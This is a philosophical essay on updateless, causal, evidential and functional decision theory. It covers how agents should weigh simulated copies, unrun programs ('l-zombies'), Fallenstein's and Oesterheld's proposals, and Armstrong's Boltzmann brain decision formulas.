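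Philosophers disagree about what such books prove. Schwarz argues in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* that falling for one does not show that Beauty is irrational, at least if she is a halfer. DiGiovanni defends even the evidential agent that counts its copies. If this agent can commit before the toss, when it has nothing to update on, it sees that the two bets together lose money and commits to refusing one. If it had no such chance, it now has good reason to believe that the coin landed heads and that the world in which it landed tails probably does not exist. DiGiovanni sees no reason for the agent to give that world the weight it had before the toss. He also objects to choosing one's credences to fit one's decision theory, because the probability that the coin landed heads should not depend on whether one is a causal or an evidential agent, or on how much one cares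 about one's copies.

The objection to fitted credences is a good objection to adopting SIA or SSA because the assumption leads to the right bets. It does not apply to the updateless agent, which bets without using either. The defence of updating is harder to assess, because it depends on whether a choice should be good from the agent's present standpoint or from an earlier one. But DiGiovanni's agent would make the same commitment as the updateless agent if given the chance before the toss, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks.

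The result also depends on which prior the agent uses. DiGiovanni suggests that an agent that makes itself updateless should use the probabilities it has at that moment, including any it reached by counting copies. Suppose the agent in the coin example becomes updateless after the toss, when it has already used SIA to raise the probability of heads to 1000/1001. Its new "prior" then includes the 999 inert copies. Their outputs still cancel, but heads keeps the extra weight they gave it, so the agent accepts Bet 1.

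## Copies inside a predictor

Inert copies cancel only if nobody outside them responds to their output. The predictor's model in the button example doesn't meet this condition. It can't press the button, but $1,000,000 depends on its output and only $1,000 depends on the robot's.

Some predictors can do without a copy. Neal describes predictors who sort people into categories, perhaps by church membership or bowling scores, and expect each person to choose as others in the same category have chosen. Such a predictor could easily exceed the 50.05% accuracy above which evidential and causal agents disagree. But Neal argues that an accuracy of 99.99% would require simulating the person's thoughts, since a choice can depend on whether an old memory surfaces or a pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, calls the prediction problem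 "you-complete", meaning that solving it reliably would require a simulation detailed enough to be another copy of you. A program such as *S* is easy to copy, but quantum mechanics rules out a perfect copy of a person, and nobody knows whether an imperfect one would be good enough.

### Two routes to one-boxing

An agent facing a predictor who simulates it can arrive at one-boxing in two ways. In the functional way, which FDT prescribes, the agent compares the $1,000,000 it gets if both instances one-box with the $1,000 it gets if both two-box, without asking which instance it is. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a 2026 defence of FDT, uses this reasoning.

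The causal way begins with that question. As you think about the boxes, Aaronson asks, "who's to say that you're not 'actually' the simulation?" If you are, your choice has an ordinary causal effect on what the predictor puts in the opaque box. Suppose you are the real participant. Then one-boxing instead of two-boxing costs you $1,000, whatever the simulation did. If you are the simulation, it gains the real participant $1,000,000, whatever the real participant goes on to do. With credence *q* in being the simulation, the advantage of one-boxing is

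$$1{,}000{,}000\,q-1{,}000\,(1-q)=1{,}001{,}000\,q-1{,}000$$

which is positive when *q* is greater than 1/1001. This fraction is also the real participant's share of the stakes. A causal agent can therefore be almost certain that it is real and still have reason to take one box.

If the predictor runs one simulation and you can't tell which instance you are, *q* is one half and the causal comparison favors one-boxing by $499,500. The functional comparison favors it by $999,000, twice as much. Neal explains that the causal figure is the benefit from one instance's choice, and there are two instances.

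The derivation assumes that the simulation cares about the real participant's money. Neal had stated this condition when making the argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). In his version, the simulated "you" either sympathises with the real one or had already meant to give the money to charity.

The causal route also works with less accurate predictors. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor who is right 75% of the time, so one-boxing yields $750,000 on average and two-boxing yields $251,000. They suppose she tosses a fair coin, simulates the agent on tails, and fills the box at random on heads. The agent's credence that it is the simulation is then 1/3 under SIA and 1/4 under SSA, both far above 1/1001.

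With smaller prizes, the difference between 1/3 and 1/4 can matter. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) puts $2,000 in the opaque box instead of $1,000,000, which raises the threshold to 1/3. Against the 75% predictor, one-boxing and two-boxing both yield $1,500 on average. A causal agent with SIA is at the threshold, so it is correctly indifferent. With SSA, it values two-boxing $250 more than one-boxing, which is the same kind of error it made about the coin with 999 inert copies.

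### Copies that see one thing and control another

In Newcomb's problem, the simulated agent is wrong about little except where it is, but in counterfactual mugging it is also wrong about how the coin landed. Vladimir Nesov, who posed the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), counts payoffs from zero, not from Dai's starting $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying $100 if you lose, which earns you $10,000 if you win, has an expected value of $4,950, and refusing is worth nothing. You hear about the game only after the toss, so you had no chance to commit yourself, and you will never meet the predictor again, so paying now gains you nothing.

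On the winning side, however, the predictor has to work out what you would have done on the losing side. If she does this by simulation, she runs a copy of you that sees a losing coin and hears a request for $100. The copy is mistaken about the coin and has no real money, but $10,000 depends on its answer. A causal agent that hears the request might be this copy. If it assigns probability *q* to being the copy, the expected value of paying is 10,000*q* − 100(1 − *q*) dollars, which is positive when *q* exceeds 1/101. Each side of the coin produces one instance that hears the request, so *q* is one half and the value is again $4,950.

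Nesov adds a postscript with a case that weakens the causal argument for paying. The coin is deterministic and lands on the losing side in nearly every branch of a quantum multiverse. A predictor who simulates the agent only after a win then almost never runs the simulation, so a causal agent has hardly any chance of being the simulated copy. An updateless agent still pays if its prior gives each side a probability of one half. Benja Fallenstein later considered the extreme case, a program that nobody ever runs.

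The two routes can also diverge when the predictor runs more than one simulation. Suppose she asks for $101 on the losing side, while on the winning side she runs two simulations and awards $100 only if both pay. A policy of paying loses 50 cents on average, so the functional agent refuses. A causal agent that expects all its instances to pay has credence 2/3 that it is one of the simulations, and either simulation would forfeit the $100 by refusing, so it values paying at 2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33 and keeps paying. If it expected its instances to refuse, it would keep refusing. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues that causal and functional agents with correct beliefs must act alike when a predictor simulates them, but here, as in Dorothea's dilemma, the causal agent can settle on a losing policy.

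Nesov's later puzzle Counterfactual Calculation separates what an instance sees from what it controls without using a simulation. A test asks whether *Q*, a number given by a complicated formula, is even. You have no idea, but your calculator, which is right 99% of the time, shows "even". A trustworthy predictor then asks you to choose the answer written on the test sheet in the alternative case where the same calculator, given the same formula, showed "odd". Your choice replaces whatever you would have written there yourself.

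The updateless agent dictates "odd", even though it would bet heavily on "even" in its own case. You are 99% sure that *Q* is even, and its parity is the same in both cases. But the answer you dictate has an effect only where the display shows "odd", and by the prior, *Q* is odd in 99% of those cases. If you write "even" on your own sheet and dictate "odd" for the other, the answer is right with probability 0.495 + 0.495 = 0.99. If you dictate "even" as well, it is right with probability 0.495 + 0.005 = 0.5.

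This result assumes that the predictor visits only when the display shows "even". Suppose instead that she visits one case at random, whatever its display shows, and applies the dictated answer to the other. Always dictating the displayed answer and always dictating the opposite are then each right 99% of the time. The agent's evidence about *Q* is the same under both arrangements, but the effects of its policy differ.

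A copy can also be wrong about which problem it faces. In Newcomb's Revenge, a predictor simulates people in the ordinary Newcomb problem and pays $1,000,000 to anyone whose simulation takes both boxes. People who would one-box in the ordinary problem leave with $1,000, and people who would two-box leave with $1,001,000. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* excludes such cases from comparisons of decision theories, because each has a mirror image that rewards the opposite choice.

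That may be fair for a contest between theories, but an agent still has to decide what to do if such predictors might exist. In an example from the discussion below the essay, an agent sees an ordinary Newcomb problem worth about $1,000 but might be a simulation in a version of the Revenge worth $1 billion. If it cares equally about both outcomes, it should two-box. An agent therefore cannot tell from its input alone what its answer controls, and also needs a prior over who might be running copies of it and what they would do with the results.

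### Consciousness and selfishness

In Bomb, a case due to the philosopher William MacAskill, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and Right is empty but costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion times, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right. According to FDT you should take Left, since an agent with that policy almost never faces a bomb and never pays the $100. Some defenders of FDT add that you might be the simulation, in which case there is no bomb to fear and your choice decides whether the real person will face one. Bentham's Bulldog, whose essay discusses the case, finds this suggestion bizarre.

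Bentham's Bulldog objects that you know you are not the simulation, because you are conscious and we can stipulate that it isn't. Readers of the essay replied that if consciousness affected your choice, an unconscious simulation would choose differently and be a poor predictor. An accurate simulation must reproduce whatever leads to your choice, including the step "I am conscious, so I am real". If that step leads you to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, the simulation took both too, and your opaque box is empty.

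This reply shows that the reasoning costs money, but not that it is mistaken. You may know that you are conscious even if an unconscious process would return the same words. Neal assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation would be conscious, but accepts that if it were not, you would know that you were not the simulation and should treat the prediction like one based on categories, which for Neal means taking both boxes. So if its premise is true, the objection defeats the causal route. It does not affect the functional route, which requires only that the two outputs match. (Bentham's Bulldog also denies that there is any fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm, which would be a problem for the functional route.) Consciousness makes no difference to the coupling either, since the predictor fills the box according to the simulation's output whether or not the simulation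 feels anything.

The other objection is that a selfish simulation would not care what happens to the real person. Neal agrees that such a simulation should choose as if it were real, because if it is a simulation, its choice affects nothing it cares about. A causal agent would then take both boxes. But Neal doubts that this kind of selfishness is coherent. Who you are changes from minute to minute, so if you cared only about the individual making the choice, and not about someone very like you, you would have no reason to care about your own future.

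One reader replied with this case. Someone makes a copy of you, then asks one of the two to choose between one scoop of ice cream for itself and two for the other. Before the copying, you might turn out to be either one, so you want whoever is asked to give two scoops to the other. But if you are selfish and are the one asked, you take the single scoop. A selfish agent would therefore want to commit in advance to giving the two scoops. Such an agent disagrees with its earlier self, as the causal agent does in counterfactual mugging, though this does not make selfishness incoherent.

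The causal route doesn't require the simulation to care very much. Suppose it values a dollar for the real participant at *k* times what the real participant does. One-boxing is then better when

$$1{,}000{,}000\,k\,q>1{,}000\,(1-q)$$

so at *q* = ½ the simulation needs to care only a thousandth as much. The objection is stronger with the smaller prizes in Bentham's Bulldog's essay, where *k* must be more than one half.

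Selfishness does not affect the functional agent's choice in Newcomb's problem. The simulation gets nothing under either policy, while the real participant gets $1,000,000 or $1,000, so one-boxing is still the better policy. Neal notes that an evidential agent also still takes one box. The objection doesn't arise for *S*, because its instances in the predictor's machine and in the robot share the same sole goal of increasing the robot owner's wealth.

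In Bomb, the causal route gives less support to taking Left than its defenders suggest. It requires the simulation to see the same note as the real person. Otherwise anyone who reads the note knows they are real, and the functional agent can also choose differently in the simulation and in reality, because its inputs differ. Suppose the simulation does see the note, and you expect your instances to take Right. The real person will then almost certainly find the note, so you are as likely to be real as simulated. Taking Left would mean a 50% chance of burning to death to save $100, so you take Right. If you instead expect your instances to take Left, a real person finds the note only when the predictor errs, so you are almost certainly the simulation, and taking Left keeps the bomb out of the box. Either way, you do what you expected to do, so a causal agent has a reason to take Left only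 if it already expects to.

Bentham's Bulldog grants that a disposition to take Left may be good to have, but denies that acting on it is rational once the bomb is in the box. This is the disagreement about whether to choose by the prior, and the possibility that the agent is a simulation does not settle it.

### Outputs that are seldom read

A predictor may also run a copy and then ignore the result. Suppose she always simulates the agent in Newcomb's problem, but looks at the result only with probability *r*, and otherwise tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the box. Judged in advance, a policy of one-boxing adds an expected *r* × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, so it pays if *r* is greater than 1/1000. A causal agent with *q* = ½ reaches the same threshold, because it multiplies the simulation's effect by *r*.

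Now suppose she runs the simulation only with probability *r*, but always reads it when she does. From the earlier standpoint, nothing has changed. Under SIA, the agent's credence that it is the simulation is *r*/(1 + *r*), which exceeds 1/1001 exactly when *r* exceeds 1/1000. A causal agent with SIA therefore makes the same choice whether she sometimes doesn't run the simulation or sometimes doesn't read it. Under SSA, the credence is *r*/2, so the causal agent one-boxes only when *r* exceeds 2/1001.

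Cooper and colleagues generalise this in a theory of self-locating belief that does not need literal simulations. The agent's credence that it is some part of its surroundings depends partly on a weight reflecting how strongly that part responds to changes in the agent's policy. A part that does not respond can have a weight of zero. The weights are not unique, because a smaller weight can be paired with a larger effect per choice. However, every permissible set of weights makes the same policies acceptable to a causal agent. The theory applies whenever the dependence on the agent's policy is differentiable.

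A simulation may also matter only if others disagree. Neal considers a predictor who runs three simulations and goes by the majority. If every instance one-boxes with probability *p*, a given simulation decides the outcome only when the other two split, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The agent has a credence of 3/4 that it is one of the simulations, so the advantage of one-boxing is

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 2p(1-p)\cdot 1{,}000{,}000-\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 1{,}000$$

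At *p* = 1 this expression is −$250. If everyone else is sure to one-box, no single simulation can change the majority, so a causal agent would two-box for the extra $1,000. The best policy in advance is to one-box with probability 0.99983, which makes the expression zero and yields eight cents more on average than certain one-boxing. Always two-boxing is also stable, because a lone one-boxing simulation loses the vote. A causal agent that starts by two-boxing therefore keeps doing so and gets $1,000.

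These cases show that wiring to the agent's limbs is too narrow a test of which copies to include in a decision. By that test, every simulation in this section is as irrelevant as a Boltzmann brain, however often someone reads it. A better test keeps the earlier procedure of overwriting one output at a time, but looks at the expected value of everything the agent cares about, *V*, instead of what its actuators do. Instance *i* matters if, for some outputs *y* and *y*′ and some setting *o* of the other outputs,

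$$\mathbb{E}(V \mid \mathrm{do}(O_i=y,\ O_{-i}=o))\;\neq\;\mathbb{E}(V \mid \mathrm{do}(O_i=y',\ O_{-i}=o))$$

The difference is $1,000 for the robot and *r* × $1,000,000 for the predictor's model, which is $10,000 if she reads 1% of her results and $100 if she reads one in ten thousand. The robot's press outweighs the model's output once *r* falls below 1/1000, but the model is inert only when *r* is zero. The size of the difference can serve as an *importance weight*, a measure of how much an instance's output can change what the agent values.

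Weighing instances one by one still requires care. When all three of Neal's simulations are certain to one-box, overwriting any one of them changes nothing, so each has zero weight in the actual situation. But an agent that discarded all three as inert would take both boxes, as would all three simulations, costing it $999,000. The test avoids this mistake because it covers every setting of the other outputs, including those in which the other two simulations disagree.

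## Programs that are never run

A predictor can sometimes work out what an algorithm would return without running an instance of it, which leaves no output to overwrite. For example, she may know someone's opinions well enough to tell how they would answer a question that nobody ever asks them. No brain or computer then runs the person's algorithm on that question, but a large sum of money can still depend on the answer they would have given.

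Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called this limiting case an *l-zombie*, short for "logical philosophical zombie". An ordinary philosophical zombie has a body and brain that work like anyone else's but has no experiences. An l-zombie is a program that would compute a person's thoughts, including "I think, therefore I am", if anyone ran it, but nobody ever does. Nobody needs to have written it down, because Fallenstein treats programs as mathematical objects, like numbers. Fallenstein also supposes that only a physical run produces consciousness.

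Fallenstein suspects there are no l-zombies. If space is infinite, or if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, every physically possible brain probably occurs somewhere. But the evidence for this is not overwhelming, so the argument assumes a small universe, in which only a tiny share of possible minds ever run.

### The case for believing that one exists

If a thinker in the small universe refuses to treat its experiences as evidence that someone who has them physically exists, it can use only its prior to judge whether it is running. Nearly all possible minds never run, so it must conclude that it is almost certainly an l-zombie.

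One might object that our world seems to follow simple laws, which deserve a high prior probability. Fallenstein replies that nobody has found the exact laws. Perhaps the real universe has simple laws, while we belong to a messy simulation that nobody runs. A thinker also cannot hold all the evidence for simple laws in mind at once, and some possible program starts with false memories of having checked that evidence. Even if the real laws are simple, the thinker's only evidence that they would produce this particular thinker is that it exists, which it has refused to use as evidence.

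Fallenstein rejects this conclusion and asks what would happen if everyone updated on their own existence instead. A living person infers "I have experiences, so I physically exist" and is right. The l-zombie's program contains the same inference with a false conclusion, but nobody ever experiences that thought. Every such thought that someone consciously has is therefore true, so Fallenstein provisionally endorses updating.

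One reader objected that the l-zombie doesn't make a mistake. To say that it wrongly believes itself conscious, we have to take its belief from a world where someone runs it and its lack of consciousness from a world where nobody does. In any one world, the program either thinks nothing or is right. This objection would make updating look even safer if beliefs mattered only for their truth, but they also lead to choices, and Fallenstein's defence works only as long as nothing depends on what an l-zombie would choose.

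### A coin with one chance in a thousand

Fallenstein's counterexample is a counterfactual mugging with higher stakes. A trustworthy predictor tells you that she has tossed a coin with a 1/1000 chance of heads, and that it landed heads. She offers to do one of two things:

- (A) create a friendly AI, which would give humanity a good future, or
- (B) destroy humanity.

Before the toss, she predicted what you would choose on heads. If the coin had landed tails, she would have created the friendly AI if she expected you to choose (B), and destroyed humanity if she expected (A) or couldn't tell.

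Under the prior, a policy of choosing (B) leads to the good outcome with probability 0.999, and a policy of choosing (A) with probability 0.001. If you expected such an offer tomorrow, you would want to become someone who chooses (B). But if you update on hearing that the coin landed heads, (A) saves humanity for certain and (B) kills everyone.

Now suppose that the predictor doesn't simulate you. If the coin lands tails, nobody ever hears that it landed heads, so the version of you that hears this is an l-zombie. Its choice still decides whether humanity survives. Updating is therefore no longer harmless, because humanity dies if the l-zombie reasons "I exist, so the coin must have landed heads, so I should choose (A)". The living person reasons in the same way because both have the same program.

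This case also removes a causal agent's reason to give the updateless answer. If the predictor runs a simulation on tails, a causal agent that hears "heads" can suspect that it is the simulation. With SIA, it gives this a credence of 0.999 and chooses (B). If she relies on the agent's old letters, there is no simulation for the agent to be, so it chooses (A), even though both predictors reward the same policies. Armstrong has argued that it shouldn't matter whether a predictor simulates you or merely predicts you. For a functional agent it doesn't matter, provided the prediction depends on the agent's decision function.

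We can't apply the earlier test for which instances matter to the l-zombie, because it has no output to overwrite. But we can overwrite the predictor's conclusion about what you would choose. If the coin lands tails, this changes whether humanity survives, so her conclusion has an enormous importance weight even though it isn't a run of your algorithm. An agent that listed only the processes that compute its decision function would miss her conclusion.

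### Whether anyone can predict a program without running it

Some readers denied that an l-zombie could have such influence. They argued that its choice can affect something only if someone works out what it would choose, which amounts to running it, so it is no longer an l-zombie. Fallenstein answered that a predictor could use other evidence, such as a person's comments on a forum. The person was conscious while writing the comments, but was only thinking about the predictor's offer, not facing it. On this view, a program can run on many inputs and still be an l-zombie with respect to an input it never receives.

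The sceptics' best example is a man who says he has no JavaScript interpreter on his computer, only a tool that reads JavaScript code, determines what the output would be if someone ran it, and displays the result. That tool is an interpreter. A different example supports Fallenstein. Someone has seen a program return 2 for 1, 10 for 5 and 200 for 100, and predicts that it would return 20,000 for 10,000. This person has a theory about the program but hasn't run it.

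Both examples are convincing, so what matters is how good the prediction has to be. Suppose that on tails the predictor is right with probability *a* and otherwise expects the opposite choice. Choosing (B) is then the better policy if

$$0.999a > 0.001+0.999(1-a)$$

which holds when *a* is above about 50.05%. Someone who has read your views on counterfactual mugging could easily do better than that. Neal may be right that near-perfect prediction of a person requires a simulation, but an l-zombie's choice can matter with a far less accurate predictor.

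### A star that never turned purple

In 2010, Fallenstein argued that the only reason to choose (B) is that you would have wanted to make yourself into someone who does. A variant of the case separates this reason from the updateless one. The predictor now says that she tossed the coin a million years ago, and that on tails she would have turned Alpha Centauri purple. You have always known that Alpha Centauri isn't purple, so you never had a motive to become someone who chooses (B) here. By the 2010 argument, you should therefore choose (A).

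Fallenstein later gave up this argument because it assumes you know you are not an l-zombie. If the coin had landed tails, nobody with your memories of an ordinary star would exist. But the program with those memories would still have a definite output, and the predictor would have acted on it. Fallenstein now thinks (B) is most likely correct even in this variant.

This variant widens a disagreement that looked narrow in the case of the coin and its 999 inert copies. In that case, an agent that updates could still commit before the toss to doing what the updateless agent would do. It cannot do so in this variant, because it has had the decisive evidence all its life. Anyone who accepts updateless choices only as a form of commitment should therefore choose (A).

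Fallenstein distinguishes how to act from what to feel, and concludes that you should choose (B) and be "deeply sad about it". By the prior, you have very probably saved humanity when you announce (B), but a conscious person would feel cheerful about this only if the coin landed heads, just before humanity's destruction. If it landed tails, humanity is saved, but the cheerfulness belongs to an l-zombie and nobody feels it.

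The same distinction underlies Fallenstein's dispute with Dai over the Great Filter, whatever prevents most life from producing a civilisation that spreads through space. Suppose a predictor lets you choose between destroying the world now and having destroyed it a million years ago. Dai prefers the later date, which at least gives humanity the time it has had, and infers that it would be good news to learn that the filter lies ahead of us. Fallenstein agrees about the choice but rejects the inference, because nobody would be here to receive any news if the world had been destroyed a million years ago. The only people who can learn where the filter lies are therefore those for whom a late filter is bad news.

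According to Fallenstein, an ideal AI would not need "I compute, therefore I am" as a basic principle, because the AI could choose correctly without it. Humans may still want to know what the physical world is like, even if the answer changes none of their decisions.

### Choices that affect whether the chooser exists

In a later post, Fallenstein gave a further reason not to update on one's existence. In the example, you wake up in 2100 after decades in suspension, and a predictor hands you a button that does nothing except hurt you if you press it. She tells you that either humanity has flourished and she predicted that you would press the button, or humanity has died out and she predicted that you would not. In any other case she would have woken you without giving you the button.

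You should obviously leave the button alone, since pressing it cannot bring anyone back. But a simple rule for updating leads to the opposite answer. Suppose that flourishing and extinction are equally likely beforehand, that humanity's survival is worth *L*, that the pain costs 1, and that the predictor errs with probability *ε*. For each policy, the agent finds the probability that humanity has flourished, given that it holds the button and follows that policy. The values are

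$$\mathrm{press:}\;(1-\varepsilon)L-1 \qquad \mathrm{leave:}\;\varepsilon L$$

so if *L* is large and errors are rare, the agent presses. It treats its own existence, as someone holding the button, as a lever on history. By the prior, pressing is worth *L*/2 − 1/2 and leaving the button alone is worth *L*/2, so an updateless agent leaves it alone.

Fallenstein also tries treating the update as a preference. The agent keeps its prior but assigns zero utility to every outcome in which the version of it that holds the button doesn't exist. This halves both values above, and the agent still presses. Another defect of the rule is that an agent that can decide whether it will ever exist chooses to exist whenever the resulting world has utility above zero. Adding the same constant to all utilities can therefore change its choice, although doing so normally makes no difference.

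An agent could take a middle position and care somewhat less about worlds where it doesn't exist. One reader illustrates this with a counterfactual mugging in which the prize is $101 and the payment is $100. A fully updateless agent pays, because the policy of paying gains 50 cents on average. An agent that discounts the world where it wins the prize by even 1% refuses. The case doesn't determine the discount, so it has to come from the agent's values.

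The problem may be the word "exist". In the discussion of his *EDT with updating double counts*, Paul Christiano suggests that excluding worlds where you don't exist should mean excluding worlds where your current decision has no effects. He finds it unclear in what sense you are absent from a world that contains something perfectly correlated with your choice. By this standard, you "exist" on tails in Fallenstein's first case, even though nobody runs you there.

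Excluding worlds in this sense doesn't change any decisions. Those worlds already cancel out when the agent compares policies, and rescaling the remaining probabilities doesn't change how the policies rank. As someone pointed out in a reply to Christiano, the agent might as well skip the update.

### An agent that pretends to be an l-zombie

Oesterheld used the l-zombie for a different purpose. He doubted whether any fact settles which processes implement an algorithm, so he wanted a decision theory that doesn't need such facts. His two button problems show why this matters. In both, the first button adds 1 unit of utility and the second subtracts 50, but in One Button Per World only one of the two agents is real. The table gives the value of pushing compared with not pushing, assuming that the agents always choose alike and that an agent unsure which of the two it is, or which world it is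 in, gives each possibility a probability of one half.

| Problem | Does the second agent count as you? | Causal agent | Evidential agent | L-zombie variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Button Per Agent | Yes | −24.5, leaves it | −49, leaves it | −49, leaves it |
| One Button Per Agent | No | +1, pushes | −49, leaves it | −49, leaves it |
| One Button Per World | Yes | −24.5, leaves it | −24.5, leaves it | −24.5, leaves it |
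| One Button Per World | No | +1, pushes | +1, pushes | −24.5, leaves it |

The classification affects the causal agent's choice in both problems, but it affects the evidential agent's choice only in One Button Per World, where that agent must decide what counts as a world containing it before it can rule a world out.

Oesterheld considered saying that a process implements a program to the extent that its results correlate with the program's output. But merge sort and insertion sort return the same list for every input and compute it in very different steps, so matching outputs don't show that two processes have similar experiences. A single number also can't describe how two variables depend on each other. His *l-zombie variant of evidential decision theory* (LZEDT) keeps the correlations but drops the claim that whatever is correlated with the agent is the agent.

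The agent adds a fictional copy of itself to every world model. This copy has no physical effects, and the agent reasons as if it were certain to be the copy. Since the copy appears in every world, the agent's observations can't rule any world out. Write *Z*(*x*) for what the fictional copy returns on input *x*. The agent chooses

$$\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}(V\mid Z(x)=a)$$

whereas an ordinary evidential agent also conditions on having observed *x*. Oesterheld does not claim that the copies are real, or that anyone is secretly an l-zombie.

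Correlation then does what bridge hypotheses were meant to do. A world that contains only rocks does not affect the comparison, however high its prior, because nothing in it varies with *Z*(*x*). A world with many closely correlated agents affects the comparison more, because more of what happens in it varies with *Z*(*x*). In the case of the coin with 999 inert copies, the agent values Bet 1 at −$0.50, as the updateless agent does, without using a rule for self-locating credence.

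A causal agent can't use the same device, because the fictional copy causes nothing. A causal agent that pretended to be the copy would be indifferent between all its options. Oesterheld notes that one could redefine causation so that the copy "logically causes" the choices of its physical instances. That would bring the theory close to FDT.

### What the fiction costs

LZEDT is updateless in an unusually strong sense. An ordinary evidential agent that rewrites itself to be updateless still keeps what it knew at that moment, including that it exists. An LZEDT agent never uses any of that knowledge, even the fact that it exists. As one would expect, it pays in counterfactual mugging, but it also refuses to press the button in One Button Per World. Oesterheld says it refuses even if the second world very obviously contains no implementation of LZEDT.

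This last claim needs a qualification. Suppose that whoever or whatever controls the second button is more likely to push it, by an amount *d*, if the fictional copy returns "push" than if it doesn't. With the two worlds equally likely, pushing is worth

$$\tfrac12\cdot 1-\tfrac12\cdot 50d$$

so the agent refuses only if *d* is above 1/50. A clockwork arm might meet this condition if its builder had guessed what the agent would do and set the arm to match. The arm implements no decision theory, but the agent would still give up a certain gain in its own world because of it. If a coin toss controls the second button, *d* is zero and the agent pushes.

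With the clockwork arm, the agent gives up 1 unit to avoid a loss in a world that its own observations would normally rule out. Oesterheld finds this counterintuitive and thinks that ordinary updatelessness is best justified by commitment. He also concedes that LZEDT could be seen as "a very wrong approach" to finding oneself in the world, since it maps the agent onto a fiction rather than its real instances. He suggests that it might be more reasonable to keep ordinary evidential theory and count anything that could be you as you.

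Oesterheld is also unsure what LZEDT implies in Johannes Treutlein's Coin Flip Creation problem. A predictor tells you that she created you after tossing a coin. If it landed heads, she made you a one-boxer and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box, and if it landed tails, she made you a two-boxer and left the box empty. Treutlein argues that the evidential agent is right to one-box, but a later post, *No, EDT did not get it right all along*, rejects that conclusion. LZEDT is hard to apply here because the predictor made the physical agent but not the fictional copy, and whether the copy's output is evidence about the coin depends on details that the fiction leaves open.

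LZEDT also inherits the *5-and-10 problem* from evidential theory. An agent that knows its own program can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It looks for a proof of what it would get in each case and then takes the better option. Consider the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If the agent found a proof of this, it would take the $5. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it follows that the statement is provable, so the agent can find the proof and take the $5.

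Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, writing for MIRI, call this a *spurious proof*. More generally, an agent may avoid an option it wrongly judges to be bad, and so never get the feedback that would correct the mistake. An evidential agent has a similar difficulty even if it doesn't search for proofs. If it is certain that it will take the $5, taking the $10 has probability zero, so the expected payoff conditional on taking the $10 is undefined. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses why evidential decision theory is hard to formalise in a deterministic environment. Adding a fictional copy doesn't help, because the copy runs the same program and its output is just as predictable.

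One remedy is for the agent that searches for proofs to "play chicken" by taking any action it can prove it will not take. If its proof system is sound, it can then never prove in advance that it will leave the $10 behind.

### Dai's reply

When Oesterheld published the idea, Dai replied that the original updateless decision theory (UDT) already handled the problem this way. Dai had intended UDT as a form of evidential theory in which the "action" is the fact that a certain source code implements a certain policy. LZEDT seemed more complicated to Dai, who asked what further problems it solved.

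Earlier discussions support Dai. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger called UDT the only framework he knew of that might avoid bridges, by "doing away with updatable hypotheses altogether". In Vladimir Slepnev's explanation of how this would work, the agent has a description of its own program and a model of the world, such as a cellular automaton that contains a computer. It tries to prove theorems of the form "if my program maps these inputs to these outputs, the world behaves in this way". To prove one, it may have to discover that certain transistors carry out its program, but nobody has to give it a rule for recognising them. Dai endorsed this explanation.

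Oesterheld answered that he had known UDT avoids bridges, but not that Dai preferred a purely evidential version. He thinks LZEDT is equivalent to the most natural evidential theory of this kind, and that the main difference is the motivation. Many people had abandoned evidential theory because of cases like the smoking lesion, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and an evidential agent seems to avoid smoking for no good reason. Oesterheld doesn't accept that objection, and arrived at the same kind of theory because of the problem of bridges. He also listed two technical differences: LZEDT does not choose a whole policy at once, and it still updates on what it learns about logic.

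Dai seems to be right on the main point. In McAllister's formula for UDT, the agent evaluates each policy by supposing that its algorithm implements that policy, without first checking that the world contains the algorithm. The fictional copy makes the same supposition easier to picture.

Slepnev also pointed out a drawback of avoiding bridges this way. If the agent evaluates worlds directly and not through its perceptions, its designers have to define its goals in terms of the basic physics of each world. To make an agent that produces paperclips, they would have to specify which arrangements of cells in the automaton are paperclips, but people know paperclips only by how they look and feel. The designers would therefore need a bridge to define the agent's goals, even though the agent doesn't need one to find itself.

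## Copies whose own experiences have value

A sealed simulation can't affect anything outside itself, but its decision may make its next few seconds pleasant or painful. If the agent cares how its copies feel, the simulation's experiences no longer cancel out when the agent compares policies.

### Armstrong's two formulas

Armstrong gives a causal and a functional formula for this situation in *Boltzmann brain decision theory*. Both divide the agent's preferences into *U*, its goals in the outside world, and *H*, happiness. A causal agent needs to consider only the brains that it might itself be, which are its exact copies. The value of an action *a* is

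$$P_B\,[U_B(a)+H_B(a)]+(1-P_B)\,[U(a)+H(a)]$$

Here *P*<sub>B</sub> is the agent's credence that it is a Boltzmann brain at this moment. *U*(*a*) and *H*(*a*) are the expected values of *U* and *H* if the ordinary agent takes action *a*, and *U*<sub>B</sub>(*a*) and *H*<sub>B</sub>(*a*) are the corresponding values if a Boltzmann brain takes it. A brain that lasts ten seconds or less can do almost nothing for goals in the outside world, so Armstrong drops *U*<sub>B</sub>(*a*).

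The functional formula is for an agent that wants the total happiness of all these brains to be as high as possible:

$$U(a)+H(a)+\sum_{b\in B_a}P(b)\,[U(a_b)+H_b(a_b)]$$

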